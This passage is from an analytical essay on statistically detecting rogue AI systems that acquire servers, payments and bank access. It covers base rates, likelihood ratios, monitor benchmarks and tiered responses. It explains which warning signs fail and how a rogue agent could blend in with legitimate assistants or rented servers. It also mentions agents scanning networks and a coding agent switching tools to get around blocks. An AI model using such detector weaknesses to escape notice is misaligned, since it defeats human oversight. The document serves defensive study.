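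Suppose 100 AI systems take resources without permission. Fifty break into other people's computers, and victims detect 40 of them. The other 50 rent servers with valid payment cards, and somebody detects one. The public record then contains 41 cases, 40 of which are break-ins. Anyone relying on that record alone would conclude that such systems almost never rent servers, although half of them did.

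The systems in the table, like those behind the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, are also unrepresentative because they began inside a known organisation. Their developers supplied processors to run on, so the agents had little reason to buy any. The developers also had logs of what the agents had done. An escaped system running on rented servers would have to pay for its compute, and nobody would have training logs to compare with a firewall's alerts.

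Victims would still notice some of what such a system did. Hugging Face detected the attack without knowing where the agents were running, and it could have done the same if they had been on rented servers. Finding out who was responsible would have been harder, because the investigation would probably have led to a rented machine and a customer's name, which might have been false or stolen, instead of to an OpenAI server.

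### Counting incidents in shared transcripts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches users' publicly shared conversations with AI systems for signs of scheming (pursuing a hidden aim while misleading the people in charge), deception and similar behaviour. It counted 698 scheming-related incidents in over 183,000 transcripts. Bollinger and colleagues, whose expert adviser works at the Centre, consider this method one of the three most promising ways to detect loss of control.

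The count amounts to about 0.4% of the transcripts, but this is not the base rate of rogue behaviour among deployed agents. Using it as the base rate in the standard example of 100 million accounts would raise the number of rogue accounts from 100 to about 380,000. The detector in that example would then appear to have a precision of about 79% instead of 0.1%, so a nearly useless alert would look reliable.

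The figure cannot serve as a base rate, mainly because people choose which conversations to share. They are more likely to post a transcript of an AI system lying or disobeying than one of an agent booking a train ticket correctly. Suppose users hold 10 billion conversations with AI systems and 10,000 of them, or one in a million, involve scheming. If users share 7% of the scheming conversations and one in 55,000 of the others, the public collection will contain 700 incidents in about 182,500 transcripts. This is almost exactly the Observatory's result, but the true rate in the example is nearly 4,000 times lower.

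Selection can also hide incidents, because users cannot report deception they have not noticed and companies seldom publish the logs of agents working on their internal systems. The transcripts alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the true rate is above or below 0.4%, or by how much.

Another difference is that the Observatory counts transcripts, whereas a detector of resource acquisition would monitor accounts, and one account can produce thousands of conversations. Most of the systems it observes presumably had a principal at the time, the user who shared the transcript. An AI system that misleads its user about a piece of code may be scheming, but it is not a rogue AI as long as the user or the developer can still stop it. Some customers or victims of a rogue AI might post what it wrote to them, but it has no user who could share a record of how it rented its servers.

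## The legitimate agent activity that surrounds the traces

A rogue AI's purchases and accounts would be easier or harder to spot depending on how many legitimate agents there are and how they behave. Most published figures on these agents come from companies that sell fraud or bot detection, which have a commercial interest in agents seeming numerous and hard to recognise.

### How much agents now do

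LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Synthetic Identities and Agentic Bots Posing as Human* (2026) draws on more than 116 billion online transactions from 2025. Agent traffic rose 450% from January to December that year, mainly in card payments and in logins at gaming and gambling sites. The company, which sells identity and fraud checks, saw no sign of malicious intent. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026) reports growth of more than 750% for the first half of 2026. Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls* quotes a LexisNexis Risk Solutions executive as saying that agent transactions had "more than doubled again in the last quarter", mostly because of personal agents.

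Growth rates are hard to use without a starting number. If both percentages measure the same thing, agent traffic in mid-2026 was about 47 times its level at the start of 2025. If total traffic stayed about the same, agents' share could have risen from one transaction in a million to one in 21,000, or from one in a thousand to one in 21.

Growth percentages can also be very large when the starting point is low. HUMAN Security (2026), which sells protection against bots, reports that traffic from AI agents and AI-enabled browsers grew 7,851% in 2025, to about 80 times its earlier level. Most of these agents looked at product listings, although a growing number reached user accounts and checkout pages. Programs that collect material for training AI models, which buy nothing, still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

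Oscilar, which sells risk software to financial companies, identified 198,538 agent sessions on financial, payment and business software platforms between 1 September and 22 October 2026, or about 3,800 a day, according to Help Net Security's *Oscilar Agentic Intelligence brings AI agent detection to real-time risk decisions*. Of all the sessions, 13% reached payment pages and 7% reached pages for account opening or applications. Oscilar released the figures as it launched a product that detects agents.

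BioCatch, another seller of fraud detection, found that nearly half of the agent interactions it detected occurred during account opening, according to Biometric Update. The gap between 7% and nearly half probably reflects differences in the two companies' customers and in the pages they monitor. BioCatch's figure would make detection harder, because a program filling in an account-opening form would not be unusual.

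In 15% of Oscilar's sessions, the agent sent no identifying header or signature, and Oscilar recognised it from device and network signals alone. But LexisNexis Risk Solutions finds that most personal agents do not declare themselves. Both could be right, because Oscilar can count only the agents it detects. If it detected every declared session (about 169,000) but only one in ten undeclared ones, the 30,000 undeclared sessions it found would be a tenth of about 300,000, and undeclared sessions would make up 64% of the total.

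### What agents pay for

Agents' cryptocurrency payments are easier to count because most blockchains are public. Many agents pay through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When an agent requests something from a paid service, the service replies with a price and a payment address, the agent's wallet signs the payment, and the service delivers. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) explains that the agent needs no account with the seller, no access key and no human approval. An inference provider that sold its output this way might have only a customer's wallet address, not their name.

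*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. With other blockchains included, the total is over 165 million payments worth more than $50 million, according to FintecDaily, or about 30 cents each on average. About 87% of payments were for 10 cents or less. The largest category of purchase was the output of AI models, so many legitimate agents already pay for the compute behind their own work.

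It is uncertain how much of this is real trade. Adams (2026) reports in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* that volume on x402 fell 93% in 2026 while many related start-ups entered the market, which suggests that the technology is ahead of demand. A running total like Chainalysis's can't show such a fall because it can only rise. It also counts developers' trials together with purchases that somebody needed.

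The amounts are small too. At the $75 a day that Bollinger and colleagues estimate for a highly active agent, $50 million would keep about 1,800 such agents running for a year. A rogue AI that paid through x402 would therefore have much less legitimate activity to hide among than on a card network. If each request cost 2 cents, an agent spending $75 a day would make 3,750 payments. The 100 rogue systems in the standard example would together make 375,000 a day, nearly as many as the 432,000 implied by FintecDaily's estimate of five a second for all agents. The base rate can therefore differ enormously between payment systems.

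None of these companies counted the servers that agents rent, although a rogue AI running its own model would need such servers. To count these servers, a cloud company would first have to work out which customers had used agents to rent them.

### Agents in customers' bank accounts

US banks faced a similar problem in the autumn of 2026. Meta had launched Muse, a personal assistant that carries out tasks for its user, and customers could give it their bank passwords. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes the banks' response. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts, citing "rogue agents" as a reason. Three days later, Citigroup said it did not permit such agents to log in or make transactions, and the broker Charles Schwab said it was blocking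 them. Bank of America also kept outside agents from moving customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 22 October, Mills (2026) broke the news that major banks were finding unvetted agents in customers' accounts. Most had the customers' permission, though some seemed to act on their own. Bank executives described the situation as horrifying.

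The evidence for this was thin. Mills relied largely on unnamed sources, and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the Axios report gave no number of affected accounts and identified no confirmed losses. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks named, had begun blocking outside agents but said it had not observed any rogue ones on its platforms.

David Sacks replied that users seemed to have authorised most of the activity and that such cases were "in no way cyberattacks", CBS News reports. He suggested that banks could let agents read an account without acting in it, and he called full access with a customer's password a different category of risk. Sacks was probably right about the typical case, but neither he nor Mills could rule out a few rogue agents among the rest.

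Accounts of what banks can detect seem to conflict. An agent using a customer's password is supposed to look just like the customer, but a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block such transactions, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Banks probably recognise some agents and miss others, and they cannot know how many they miss. Even when a bank recognises an agent, it still has to find out whether the customer sent it.

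Banks may currently catch few enough agents to check each one by hand. Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls* reports that Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week, and that its chief executive said "it's not many". At 20 a week, Schwab could phone every customer concerned. But if attempts grew as fast as LexisNexis Risk Solutions' agent traffic did in the first half of 2026, 20 a week would become 170 after six months and about 12,000 after eighteen.

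Besides security, banks have a financial motive for keeping agents out. An agent could automatically move a customer's savings from an account that pays about 0.1% interest to one that pays 3.3% or more. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year.

Banks also changed their contracts. JPMorgan's new agreement bars customers from letting outside tools log in with their details. If customers give an agent access anyway, the agreement treats them as having authorised everything it does. More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* dates the agreement to 27 October, though National Law Review says it takes effect on 1 January 2027. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens adopted similar terms in November. Citi's customers are responsible even if someone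 hacks the agent.

Under the terms summarised in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, Wells Fargo may block certain outside AI tools but does not ban agents outright, and from 24 November it may treat a tool's requests as if the customer had made them. Realtid's *Bankerna* adds that the bank accepts no duty to check an agent's authority and does not monitor agents' transactions. A customer who withdraws an agent's permission must keep proof of the withdrawal and remains liable until the bank is notified. A spokesperson said that customers can withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when this happens.

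Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove that an agent had carried on after they ordered it to stop. If its developer could not stop it either, the agent would be a rogue AI with access to a bank account.

The new terms make it clearer who pays for an agent's mistake, but they could make rogue agents harder to find. A bank that treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own has less to lose by missing a rogue agent. It may also record that agent's payments as authorised. Anyone who later trained a detector on those records would be including the rogue payments among the examples of legitimate activity.

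### How warning signs lose their value

A warning sign is useful only while few legitimate accounts show it. If half of all rogue systems sign up with several cloud companies within the same hour, and 0.01% of legitimate accounts do the same, the likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 0.01%, or 5,000. If a popular assistant then starts opening trial accounts to compare cloud prices, and soon 10% of legitimate accounts show the pattern, the ratio falls to 5, even though the rogue systems behave as before.

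In the standard example, with 100 rogue accounts among 100 million, the decline looks like this:

| Legitimate accounts showing the sign | Likelihood ratio | Rogue accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Chance that a flagged account is rogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 50 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 50 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 50 | about 1 million | about 1 in 20,000 |
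| 10% | 5 | 50 | about 10 million | about 1 in 200,000 |

This could happen quickly. Growth of 750% in six months is about 43% a month, and a sign that spread at that rate would go from the first row to the last in about 19 months.

Something similar has begun to happen in computer security. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of alerts that AI coding agents set off on customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Among the rules that block an action, those against stealing stored passwords and other credentials accounted for 56.2% of hits, counted per machine, and those against running suspicious commands accounted for 28.8%.

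Most of the cases Sophos describes have an innocent explanation. One popular add-on for coding agents decrypts credentials stored in the browser so that the agent can operate websites. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, but one of its rules is designed to block it. In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download Python from its official site. When the security software blocked the tool Codex was using, Codex tried variations and then switched to a different tool, which the software also blocked. Switching methods after a failure used to distinguish human intruders from simple scripts, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

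Sophos sells the security software concerned. It acknowledges that its sample is short and says the shift is not yet large. Its percentages show each rule type's share of the alerts, not how often agents trigger alerts, so they can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio.

Signs that show only that software is at work, such as inhuman speed, constant activity and forms filled in by a program, are likely to lose their value first. Signs that nobody is in charge of the software should stay useful for longer, but they are harder to observe. One possible example is a session in which control never passes between a person and the agent, though a single such session is weak evidence. A handoff suggests that somebody is supervising, but Help Net Security reports that Oscilar found handoffs in only roughly one in nine of the interactive sessions it classified. The other eight in nine had none,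 and presumably almost all of those were legitimate. Even if a rogue AI's sessions never included a handoff, the likelihood ratio for a session without one would be only nine eighths, or about 1.1. An account with hundreds of sessions and no handoffs would be stronger evidence, although some owners never step in.

An agent's failure to identify itself is also weak evidence that it is rogue. If every rogue agent stayed anonymous and 15% of legitimate agents did too, anonymity would have a likelihood ratio of about 7. If more than half of legitimate agents stay anonymous, as LexisNexis Risk Solutions' statement about personal agents suggests, the ratio is below 2.

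### A baseline that changes every month

Anomaly detection flags activity that differs from a model of normal activity. Companies build these models from past records, so the models go out of date when legitimate behaviour changes.

Suppose a bank with 10 million accounts builds its detection model in January, when agents use 0.1% of the accounts. Each month, the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the accounts that only people use and 5% of those that agents use, so the bank gets about 10,500 false alerts in January. If the number of accounts that agents use grows 8.5-fold every six months, the bank will get about 14,200 false alerts in July, and staff might attribute the increase to a busy month. The following January, it will get about 45,400.

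The bank could rebuild its model more often, but that would not fully solve the problem. At the same growth rate, agent activity nearly triples in three months, so a model built on records from three months earlier would be calibrated to only about a third of current activity. Recent records also contain undetected rogue activity, which the new model would be trained to treat as normal. Fraud investigators can remove many undetected frauds from their records because victims complain. But an account holder might not notice that their agent had gone rogue, and an AI that had opened its own account would have no account holder to complain.

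The background also changes at an uneven rate. LexisNexis Risk Solutions measured 450% growth in agent traffic over 2025, and then more than 750% in half a year, while x402 volume fell. The kind of activity changes too. Card payments and gambling logins dominated the company's agent traffic in 2025, whereas personal agents drove the growth in late 2026. In banking, Muse brought in new agents within weeks, and the banks' restrictions then blocked some of them. A sudden jump in alerts is therefore hard to interpret, because it could come from rogue systems spreading or from a company updating its shopping assistant.

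### Whether standard products make agents easier to model

Agents could also make normal behaviour more regular. People use websites in many different ways, but millions of customers may come to use the same few assistants, which each do similar tasks in similar ways. Sophos expects to adjust some of its rules for agents it knows to be harmless. The browser add-on is a good candidate because it presumably runs much the same chain of programs each time, which a rule could exempt.

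In the last row of the table, 10 million legitimate accounts show the warning sign. If 99% of them use a handful of assistants that the detector recognises and sets aside, only 100,000 remain, and the likelihood ratio rises from 5 back to 500. But if half of the rogue systems that show the sign resemble one of those assistants, the detector sets them aside too and catches 25 rogue accounts instead of 50. The ratio is then 250, which is still much better than 5, but the detector misses three quarters of the rogue accounts.

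Separate accounts for agents would help in a similar way. According to American Banker, the broker Robinhood offers accounts that isolate the agent's money, limit what the agent can do and include a switch to stop it. A company with many such accounts could learn what agents normally do without separating their activity from their owners'. On an ordinary account, a person may take over halfway through a session, and the record then mixes the person's behaviour with the agent's.

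It is unclear how consistently commercial agents will behave. Codex changed its method when the security software blocked it, and two customers may give the same assistant quite different tasks. An update can also change how every copy of an assistant behaves, so a model of normal behavior that fitted millions of accounts might fit none of them a day later.

A detector that excludes known assistants must also verify that an agent is the product it resembles, and agent credentials might help with this. But a verified assistant that no longer obeyed its owner or developer could still open the same pages in the same order.

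## How strong a signal must be to be useful

In the last example, recognising popular assistants raised the warning sign's likelihood ratio from 5 to 250. Whether 250 is high enough depends on how rare rogue accounts are and on what a bank or cloud company does when it gets an alert. Looking at an innocent customer's records does little harm, but freezing the customer's servers can do serious harm.

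### From a likelihood ratio to a probability

Bayes' rule connects the strength of a signal to the probability that an account is rogue. It is simplest when stated in odds, the ratio of rogue accounts to legitimate ones. In the standard example, the odds that a random account is rogue are about 1 to 1 million.

Suppose a population contains R rogue accounts and L legitimate ones, and a detector has a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f. It flags d × R rogue accounts and f × L legitimate ones. The odds among the flagged accounts are therefore (d × R) / (f × L), which is R/L multiplied by d/f. Since R/L is the odds before the alert and d/f is the likelihood ratio:

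**odds after an alert = odds before it × likelihood ratio**

The same rule gives the likelihood ratio that a detector needs for a chosen precision. A precision of 10% means that the detector flags one rogue account for every nine legitimate ones, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the odds before detection are 1 to 1 million, the detector needs a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000 / 9, or about 111,000. The table lists the requirements for the standard example if the detector catches half of the 100 rogue accounts.

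| Precision | Likelihood ratio needed | True alerts | False alerts | Highest false-positive rate allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 50 | 4,950 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | about 111,000 | 50 | 450 | 1 in 222,000 |
| 50% | about 1 million | 50 | 50 | 1 in 2 million |

Making a detector stricter lowers its false-positive rate but causes it to miss more rogue accounts. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people who match a minimum number of suspicious attributes. Raising that minimum cuts false alerts very quickly, but beyond a certain point real targets also fail to match, and precision may improve more slowly or level off. At extreme settings, precision approaches 100%, but the system flags almost nobody. In the standard example, a detector that flagged 5% of rogue accounts and one in 10 million legitimate accounts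 would have a precision of 33% and would miss 95 of the 100 rogue accounts.

### The same problem in computer security

In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied this reasoning to computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, producing a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If ten records count as one event, the base rate is 2 intrusions per 100,000 daily events.

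At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, this site gets about one false alarm a day. A detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught 70% of them would still have 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day, and precision falls to about 2% even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits such a detector's performance. The standard example has a base rate 20 times lower than his, so it requires an even lower false-positive rate.

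Axelsson thought the site's one security officer could tolerate at most about half of all alarms being false. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts were false. He also cited old advice to burglars to attack an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

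When Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement, every detector that looked for unusual behaviour had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high. A few other detectors came close to meeting it, including the best of those using signatures of known attacks. He doubted that those results would carry over to real networks.

The result also depends on what counts as one event, so a false-positive rate means little without the unit and period it applies to. Axelsson treated ten log records as one event for simplicity, while the detector in the standard example examines each account once. If that detector examined every account daily with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and each day's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 31% of legitimate accounts at least once in a year. The same unusual accounts would probably trigger it repeatedly, so the real share would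 be lower.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits Axelsson's argument and calculates how many people would have to check the alerts. Its example network received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets (the small units in which data travels) an hour. A typical recent detector wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, or about 442,700 an hour. If each analyst checked 12 alerts an hour, a single detector would need 36,892 analysts on every shift.

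Erbacher's calculation overstates how many analysts a network would need, because loading one web page takes many packets and software could group the alerts they cause before an analyst saw them. He acknowledges that counting sessions instead of packets makes the problem smaller, and he recommends research on removing duplicate alerts. The trend he describes is therefore more informative than the number of analysts. False-positive rates had improved at best tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by much more.

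Erbacher also argues that accuracy, the share of all cases a detector classifies correctly, is useless in this field. In the standard example, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9999% accurate.

### What a benchmark score means when rogue systems are rare

Recent tests of software that monitors AI agents use much higher base rates. *StepShield* (2026) tests detectors of misbehaving agents on a set in which 8.1% of cases are rogue, a base rate it calls realistic. Its best detector, LLMJudge, catches 95.4% of the rogue cases and wrongly flags 5.6% of the rest, so its precision is about 60%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a monitor can predict unethical actions before an agent takes them, assumes a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if, at that rate, the monitor has a precision of at least 70% and misses at most a quarter of cases. But the 8% is the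 share of user requests that are malicious, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines how detectors perform as attacks become rarer. One detector, LR-C, ranks a random attack above a random harmless case 87.9% of the time. When 2% of cases are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% are attacks, its precision is 0.4%.

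The odds rule can convert such results to the standard example's base rate. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published figures.

| Detector or standard | Base rate in the test | Precision in the test | Likelihood ratio | Precision at a base rate of one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMJudge, in *StepShield* | 8.1% | 60% | 17 | 1 in 59,000 |
| Minimum for an informative monitor, in *PreAct-Bench* | 8% | 70% | 27 | 1 in 37,000 |
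| LR-C, for hijacked agents | 2% | 7.6% | 4 | 1 in 250,000 |

These monitors review what agents do during a task and were not designed to search a bank's customers for rogue AI. They may work well for a company watching its own agents in a risky setting. The table shows only that a precision of 60% or 70% is a poor guide to a detector's value where rogue cases are far rarer.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proves a formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate, but it holds only if the rogue cases and the legitimate cases each look the same as before. Legitimate cases often look different. LR-C flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. When attacks made up 2% of cases, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all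 hard negatives.

### How much precision is enough

A signal with low precision can still be useful if acting on an alert does little harm. Let B be the benefit of acting on a rogue account and C the loss from acting on a legitimate one, both compared with doing nothing. If an account has a probability p of being rogue, acting on it brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger than the loss when p exceeds C / (B + C).

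*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) sets out this rule for medicine, where a doctor weighs a treatment's benefit to a sick patient against its harm to a healthy one. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

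The threshold odds are C/B. Suppose that stopping a rogue system is worth $10 million, a number invented for illustration. A review that costs $500 is worthwhile if the odds are better than 1 to 20,000, which in the standard example requires a likelihood ratio of about 50. An account freeze that costs an innocent customer $50,000 is worthwhile if the odds are better than 1 to 200, which requires a ratio of about 5,000. The sign with a ratio of 250 would therefore justify a review but not a freeze.

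Acting against an account can make sense even when the account is probably legitimate. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. He assumes that the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 in goodwill by refusing a legitimate one, earns 2% by approving a legitimate one and loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent one. Under these assumptions, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%.

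Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. An analyst might list $10 million as the gain from catching a rogue system and another $10 million as the loss from missing it. If these are the same $10 million, counting both wrongly doubles B and halves the required ratio.

The rule applies to each additional alert as well as to the average one. Suppose a detector flags 50 rogue accounts and 500,000 legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of 100, and reviewing them is worth the cost on average. Suppose also that the highest-scoring group contains 40 of the rogue accounts and 40,000 of the legitimate ones, leaving 10 rogue and 460,000 legitimate accounts in the lower group. Reviewing the lower group would cost $230 million and bring in only $100 million, so the company should review only the top group. Rousson and Zumbrunn express this through the curve that plots detection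 rate against false-positive rate as the detector's setting changes. The best setting is where the slope of that curve equals the required likelihood ratio.

### When reviewers run out before money does

In the standard example, a detector with a ratio of 50 and a detection rate of 50% has a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 50 rogue accounts and about a million legitimate ones. Reviewing them all at $500 each would cost about $500 million, about the same as the benefit of stopping 50 rogue systems if stopping each one is worth $10 million.

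The number of investigators also limits how many alerts a company can review. If $500 pays for ten hours of an investigator's time (again an invented figure), a million reviews take 10 million hours, a year's work for about 5,600 people. A company with 100 investigators could complete about 18,000 reviews a year. To catch half the rogue accounts with no more than 18,000 alerts, its detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.018% and a likelihood ratio of about 2,800, more than 50 times the ratio the cost calculation required.

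Staff also have to stay attentive. With a ratio of 2,800, the 100 investigators would find 50 rogue systems among 18,000 alerts, so each would see one about every two years. With a ratio of 50, an investigator who completed 180 reviews a year would wait 111 years on average to see one. Axelsson worried that operators would learn to ignore alarms. That concern is much stronger here, and an inattentive investigator may well dismiss the one real case. A manager could check investigators' attention by planting test cases in the queue, though this would take some reviewing time.

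A detector's summary score can hide how much work its false alerts create. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) describes a score that takes the base rate into account. It measures how much the detector's output reduces uncertainty about which cases are attacks, as a share of the original uncertainty. The detector first applied to the standard example catches 99% of rogue accounts and scores about 46%, although it raises roughly 1,000 false alerts for every true one. The score is useful for comparing two detectors, but an employer would still have to count the false alerts to know how many reviewers to hire.

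### Responding in steps

The more burdensome a response is, the stronger the signal needed to justify it. A company can therefore respond to a weak signal with a light measure and save the more burdensome ones for accounts that still look suspicious after further checks. It might start by keeping more detailed logs, then ask for proof that a principal is responsible for the agent, then limit the account's spending while someone reviews it, and freeze the account only as the last step.

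The numbers in this table are invented. The benefit of stopping each rogue system is still $10 million, and every step is assumed to produce new evidence.

| Response | Cost per legitimate account | Odds needed | Rogue accounts affected | Legitimate accounts affected | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log more detail | $0.10 | 1 to 100 million | 90 | 5 million | $0.5 million |
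| Ask for proof | $5 | 1 to 2 million | 80 | 500,000 | $2.5 million |
| Limit and review | $500 | 1 to 20,000 | 70 | 18,000 | $9 million |
| Freeze | $50,000 | 1 to 200 | 60 | 200 | $10 million |

The procedure costs $22 million and stops 60 rogue systems. Freezing all 5 million legitimate accounts that the first sign flagged would have cost $250 billion. At the final step, 60 of 260 accounts are rogue, a precision of 23%. The combined likelihood ratio is 300,000, compared with 18 for the first sign alone. The procedure requires about as many reviews as the 100 investigators could manage.

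The weak point is the assumption that the second step adds new evidence. The owner of the small transcription firm described at the beginning had not logged in for a month. That absence might trigger the extra logging, but it would also leave a request for proof unanswered, so the second step would add little. A rogue AI that uses a real customer's identity might satisfy the request. A later section discusses how far separate signals can reinforce one another.

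The table also simplifies the benefit of the early steps. Logging doesn't stop anything by itself, so it is useful only if a later step succeeds. A request for proof could alert a rogue AI to the investigation, and the AI might then move its money before the freeze.

Limits are probably the most useful of the four responses, because they restrain a rogue system immediately and a company can lift them if it was wrong. They may also make later detection easier. Erbacher points out that nobody can list every valid action on a general-purpose computer, but that this is feasible for a device with a narrow job, such as a drone in flight. Limiting the transcription firm's account to its usual four servers would narrow its valid actions in a similar way. The firm might never notice the limit, but an attempt to rent a fifth server would stand out.

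### Whether catastrophic stakes justify acting on any alert

The value of $10 million per rogue system might be much too low. Someone who thinks that a rogue AI could kill millions of people might put B at $10 trillion. The $50,000 freeze would then be worth its cost at odds of 1 to 200 million. A random account in the standard example has odds 200 times higher, so by this estimate the company should freeze every account without waiting for an alert.

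Higher stakes do lower the threshold, but if the argument leads to freezing 100 million accounts, that suggests something is wrong with its inputs. One problem is that the cost per account rises when many are frozen at once. A customer frozen by mistake at one cloud company could move to a competitor, but if every company froze every agent, hospitals and payment systems would fail together, and the harm would be far greater than 100 million times $50,000.

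The benefit is also hard to divide among individual systems. Suppose each of 100 rogue systems independently has a 10% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Stopping one, considered alone, appears to be worth $1 trillion. But if the detector stops 50, the chance that at least one of the others causes the catastrophe is still 99.5%, compared with almost 100% before. The average benefit per system stopped is about $1 billion, a thousandth of the apparent value. If each system had only a one in a million chance, the total risk would be almost the sum of the individual risks, and this correction would be negligible. B therefore depends on the danger from the systems that the detector misses.

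B is also a guess, and the required ratio changes in proportion to it. Two people whose estimates of B differ by a factor of 1,000 will disagree by the same factor about how strong an alert must be, and they cannot use account or payment records to determine who is right. Choosing a suitable B can make almost any policy appear justified. Acting on every alert could also reduce the benefit of responding to a real one, because frequent false alarms could make people respond less carefully.

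Great danger is a good reason to log more, ask more customers for proof and spend money on better detectors. It justifies mass freezes only if they are brief, do little harm and would stop the system. A freeze at one provider would do little to stop a rogue AI that has copies at another.

### What delay costs

So far, an alert has been worth the same whenever it arrives. But a rogue system may use the time before detection to grow. If its resources double every 10 days, a delay of d days multiplies them by 2 to the power of d/10. A system that spends $75 a day, the amount that Bollinger and colleagues estimate for a highly active agent, would be spending $4,800 a day after 60 days, or 64 times as much. These doubling times are invented, since nobody has observed such growth:

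| Delay | Growth if resources double every 10 days | Growth if they double every 2 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days | 1.15-fold | 2-fold |
| 10 days | 2-fold | 32-fold |
| 30 days | 8-fold | about 33,000-fold |
| 60 days | 64-fold | about 1 billion-fold |

The last figure is impossible in practice, because the system would be spending $80 billion a day. Growth would slow once the system ran short of money, customers or processors to rent, though a system can become difficult to stop without growing a billionfold.

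Pendleton and colleagues distinguish between detection time, which ends when someone observes the malicious activity, and reaction time, which ends when someone blocks it. Both add to the delay in stopping a rogue system. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed their agents' network scanning within about a day but let the tests continue. If a bank's detector raises an alert on the first day but the case waits three weeks for an investigator, the rogue system has those three weeks to grow.

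Waiting makes detection easier, at least if the system grows by opening more accounts. In the standard example, a likelihood ratio of 5,000 gives a precision of 0.5%. If each of the 100 rogue accounts became 64, the same detector would have a precision of about 24%, but only because the problem had become 64 times larger. Similarly, Axelsson noted that in his own example intrusions would have to make up perhaps 30% of events before the base rate stopped being a difficulty, and that a site with that many would be in serious trouble.

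The detection rate matters more for systems that copy themselves. If a system doubles its accounts every 10 days, closing half of them sets it back 10 days, and closing 99% sets it back about 66 days, or between six and seven doublings. A detector that finds half of all rogue accounts may therefore be nearly useless on its own against a system that spreads, even if it is valuable against systems that stay the same size. An investigator who finds one account would have to trace the system's other accounts through shared payment details, addresses or software.

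Detection would be harder if the system improved within days. Its doubling time would shrink as it got better at earning money or finding servers, and its behaviour would change, so a signature could be out of date before analysts finished writing it. Ten-hour human reviews would be too slow to be the main defence. Software would have to impose the first limits automatically, and those limits would have to be mild and easy to reverse because its alerts would have low precision.

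A cloud company could slow a rogue system without detecting it by capping what any new account spends in its first month and raising the cap only for customers who prove who they are and that they are in charge. A system that could open many accounts would get around the cap. The cap would also cause some inconvenience for every new customer, including the 99.9999% who are legitimate.

### Estimating how many rogue systems there are

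All these calculations use an invented base rate. Investigators could put an upper limit on the real one by auditing accounts at random. If a share r of all accounts is rogue, the chance that n random audits find none is (1 − r)^n, or roughly e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so if n audits find no rogue account, the base rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

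Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug companies use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now require it for this purpose.

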